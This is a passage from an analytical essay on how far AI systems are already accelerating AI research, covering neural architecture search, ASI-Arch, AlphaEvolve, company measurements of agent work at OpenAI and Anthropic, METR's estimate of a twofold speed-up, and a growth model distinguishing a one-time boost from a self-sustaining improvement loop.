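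Tadepalli's simulations allow a rough estimate of how much the first kind of help could matter. If a general architecture made AI's share of research tasks grow fast enough in every simulation, and changed nothing else, the proportion of simulations with an explosion would rise from 49 to 56 percent. The added 7 percent are those in which efficiency had been sufficient but the growth in AI's share of tasks had not.

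## What machines have achieved in improving AI so far

Growth models of an intelligence explosion start with AI that can already do research. Programs have designed neural networks since about 2016, and language models now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so we can compare the growth models with what AI has done so far.

### Architecture search

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated the design of networks in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their system, a small recurrent network called the controller writes a design as a list of choices, such as the height and width of each kernel and the number of kernels in each layer. The system trains that design from scratch and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. The accuracy determines a reward *R*, and training moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

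$$(R-b)\;\nabla_\theta \sum_t \ln p_\theta(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where the *a* are the choices and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. If a design does better than recent ones, the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices again. It then proposes the next design.

To classify small photographs into ten categories, the system trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors. This took 28 days, according to the group's next paper, or 61 years of work for a single processor. The best design misclassified 3.65 percent of the test pictures, compared with 3.74 percent for a comparable human design and 3.46 percent for the best human design. The search did better on text, where it found a recurrent cell that lowered the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 66.0 to 62.4. The cell also helped with another task, improving Google's translation system by 0.5 BLEU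 when it replaced the LSTM.

Two years later, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar drew designs at random from the same set of options as DARTS, a leading search method. One large network contained all the candidates, so they could compare designs without training each from scratch. Random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 55.7 for DARTS, and an error of 2.85 percent on the small photographs, compared with 2.76 percent. Much of the success of architecture search evidently came from the set of options, which people had written and which contained mostly good designs.

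Large language models now use a few parts that machines found. In 2017, Zoph, Le and a colleague searched through simple formulas for a better non-linear function and picked out *x*·σ(*x*), now called Swish, which people had already proposed by hand. It is now in the fully connected layers of Meta's Llama models and many others. In 2021, another Google group let an evolutionary program rewrite parts of the transformer. One of the changes it found was squaring the output of the rectified linear unit, which Nvidia later did in its Nemotron-4 models. These are real contributions, but changes of this kind saved little compute in Gundlach's ablations, and none of the searches found anything comparable to attention.

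### Language models as designers

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), by Yixiu Liu and colleagues, describes ASI-Arch, a system that isn't limited to a fixed set of design options. It uses language models in three roles. One proposes a change and writes the code, another trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The models can also use knowledge from about 100 research papers.

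ASI-Arch searched for better linear recurrent layers, starting from DeltaNet, the predecessor of the Gated DeltaNet layer used in several hybrid models. It ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 processor-hours, roughly 1/27 of what Zoph and Le's search used, though on newer processors. It tested designs in networks of about 20 million weights, then trained versions of the promising ones with 340 million. The paper describes 106 of the designs as state of the art.

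The best designs beat Gated DeltaNet by only about one point on an average of standard tests. Some of that margin is probably luck, because the system tried so many designs and reported the best ones. The networks were also too small to show whether the advantage would hold in larger ones. Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next and Olmo Hybrid all use layers that people designed.

The paper also reports that the number of winning designs rose in proportion to the compute used, and calls this a scaling law for scientific discovery. But a search with a constant success rate would produce the same proportional rise. The language models that proposed the designs did not change during the search, so finding a better layer did not help find the next one.

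AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, came closer to AI that improves itself. In the 2025 paper of that name, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips, which made an important operation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster on average and cut total training time by 1 percent. Another of its programs, which assigns jobs to computers, recovers about 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

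Both improvements reached production, and the first helped train successors of the models that found it. However, doubling training speed would take about 70 such gains of 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also didn't change Gemini's architecture here, since the faster code computes the same results.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent a small language model to improve. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept around 20, including adjustments to attention and the optimizer. These changes also helped a model with twice as many layers, and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent improved both the architecture and the settings, but the gain was again modest, and even the deeper model was far smaller than a commercial one.

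### Whose ideas went into the newest models

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas in its recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports their answers for two models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, though AI helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

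In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, likewise mentions "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" in the most recent models. Neither source specifies whether these contributions concerned the architecture, the data or the training procedure, but the two statements are the best evidence so far that AI has helped design a leading model rather than a small test network.

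Pachocki expects machines to achieve more, by analogy with mathematics. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year before one model, with a loss of about 0.76, suddenly began to produce important results. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often overlooked simple insights for years. The transformer is arguably one of them. But Pachocki notes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

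### How much of the work agents do

The companies also measure how much ordinary research work AI does:

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | share of approved code written by AI | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
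| OpenAI | success without help on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | success without help on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

Chan and colleagues cite both Anthropic figures, the second from a September report by the company. The first includes code that an agent writes while a researcher gives it step-by-step instructions and checks every result. The second covers only work that AI completes itself while people supervise at a high level, so it is much more relevant to automation. It is still a share of work and not of progress, because a routine job and a new idea may take the same amount of work but differ enormously in value.

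OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research work. An AI-based program classified the tasks researchers had given to agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

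Experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August, although the company's supply of compute had grown too. OpenAI claims to have achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

The follow-up report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, breaks down the success rates by type of work. In October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently. OpenAI warns that the overall rise may be partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate.

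In the same report, researchers said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, each person's output has risen by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. That is a large gain for a tool that hardly worked two years earlier, but much smaller than the amount of agent activity might suggest.

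Anthropic's code figures show the same gap between activity and progress. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR dispute these assumptions, and agents may well write longer code.

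### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They reviewed data on unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

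The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of a benchmark index published by Epoch AI, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to the excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It guesses that AI causes around 80 percent of the present acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

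The result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites two caveats from METR's report, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is only about 17 percent faster, although the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

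Outsiders can't check the claim that AI is mainly responsible for the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the evidence for that claim. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster.

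If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this assessment, makes the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on training compute as well as software. With compute growing at its usual rate, software must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software research in turn needs both labour *L* and compute for experiments *K*. If they matter equally, its output is

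$$F = \sqrt{L\,K}$$

so making *F* two to three times as large with the same *K* takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

This agrees with informal polls in which Anthropic staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, and the trade OpenAI's researchers would accept implies a far smaller benefit. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't confirm that AI did.

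### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. Pachocki attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and partly to automation.

In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong describes how published losses could drop suddenly without much help from AI. The commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use compute that it had not yet put into a larger run. Published losses would stay nearly flat while the improvements accumulated and then drop within months, even if researchers had worked at the same speed all along.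 The commenter presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

The measurement might also be wrong. In his commentary on the OpenAI data, Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. A change of tokens in 2024 would not easily explain a steep fall in 2026. OpenAI itself credits most of the fall to something else, which is the main problem with using the curve as evidence for a loop.

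### What agents still do badly

OpenAI's researchers still consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Without help, agents completed only 29 percent of the tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. Infobae reports that some researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", poor output that people have to check closely before using it at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

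Weak judgement matters a great deal for self-improvement because most decisions about what to research next have no test score to show which option is better. Architecture search and AlphaEvolve can do without judgement because they have such a score. METR's main public evidence for the doubling at Anthropic is an index of easily checked tasks, so it may not reflect this weakness.

Some evidence points the other way. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI predicted better than experts which research ideas would work, at least in some situations. They also mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. The same article quotes a researcher who has no confidence that people will keep their advantage in ideas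 for long.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate ability because their tasks are cleaner than real work. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tests had implied. This objection is mainly to forecasts and is compatible with a real improvement. OpenAI's own success rates rose over the same months.

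In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI will become central to its own development but expects friction to reduce the gain at each step. He also expects more repetition and waste as more agents and compute are added. No company has published the data that could test this claim about the returns to research effort. The modest gains of ASI-Arch and Karpathy's agent after hundreds of experiments are consistent with it, though both had tiny budgets.

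AI researchers disagree about whether automating their work would lead to explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI first becomes good at programming and then at research. One at a leading company thought that a model that is really good at coding is already almost able to do research. Reports by OpenAI's researchers about their agents suggest a longer gap between the two abilities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The group isn't representative, because only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part and the interviewers looked partly for people who had published on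 the subject. The interviews also predate nearly all the measurements from 2026.

### One step or a self-sustaining loop

A new tool can speed up research once, while in a self-sustaining loop each improvement also makes the next one come sooner. The growth model of a software explosion gives some idea of how the two would differ in the data. Suppose that hiring has so far just offset the growing difficulty of new ideas, so that software improved at a steady rate *g*. Agents then multiply research effort once, by enough to double the pace. If *x* is the pace as a multiple of the old one, and people and agents otherwise work as before, then

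$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta\,g\,x\,(1-x)$$

Since *x* starts at 2, the right-hand side is negative. The pace falls back towards 1 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster than hiring can compensate. With β at 1 and the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho's group estimated, the pace falls to 1.4 times the original after six months and 1.2 times after a year.

AI's help must keep growing to hold the pace at twice its old level. Cotra makes the same argument and fears that the speed-up could compound very quickly. In this model, if research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the factor by which AI multiplies their work must also grow 2.4-fold a year. A doubled pace that lasts for years would therefore be some evidence of a continuing process rather than a single new tool.

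But a new research method can have the same effect. After METR's report came out, a commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's models had sped up similarly in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, then stayed about constant. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so their acceleration in late 2025 may be the same step a year later. Training models to reason gave researchers new easy improvements to make, which the equation above does not account for.

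In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another commenter redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits Anthropic's points quite well. A bigger or better model could cause such a jump, with AI assistance adding a smaller speed-up afterwards. One year of data from a single company can't distinguish this explanation from METR's.

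Even if AI's help is growing, some of the growth comes from running more agents. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. A software loop on a fixed stock of chips could not expand this way without large efficiency gains. METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster doesn't cover the chips used to run agents.

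The data therefore show that AI speeds up AI research, perhaps substantially, but they don't show a loop that sustains itself. Chan and colleagues similarly think that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI, which the company can meet through either observed or expected progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet"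 the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it.
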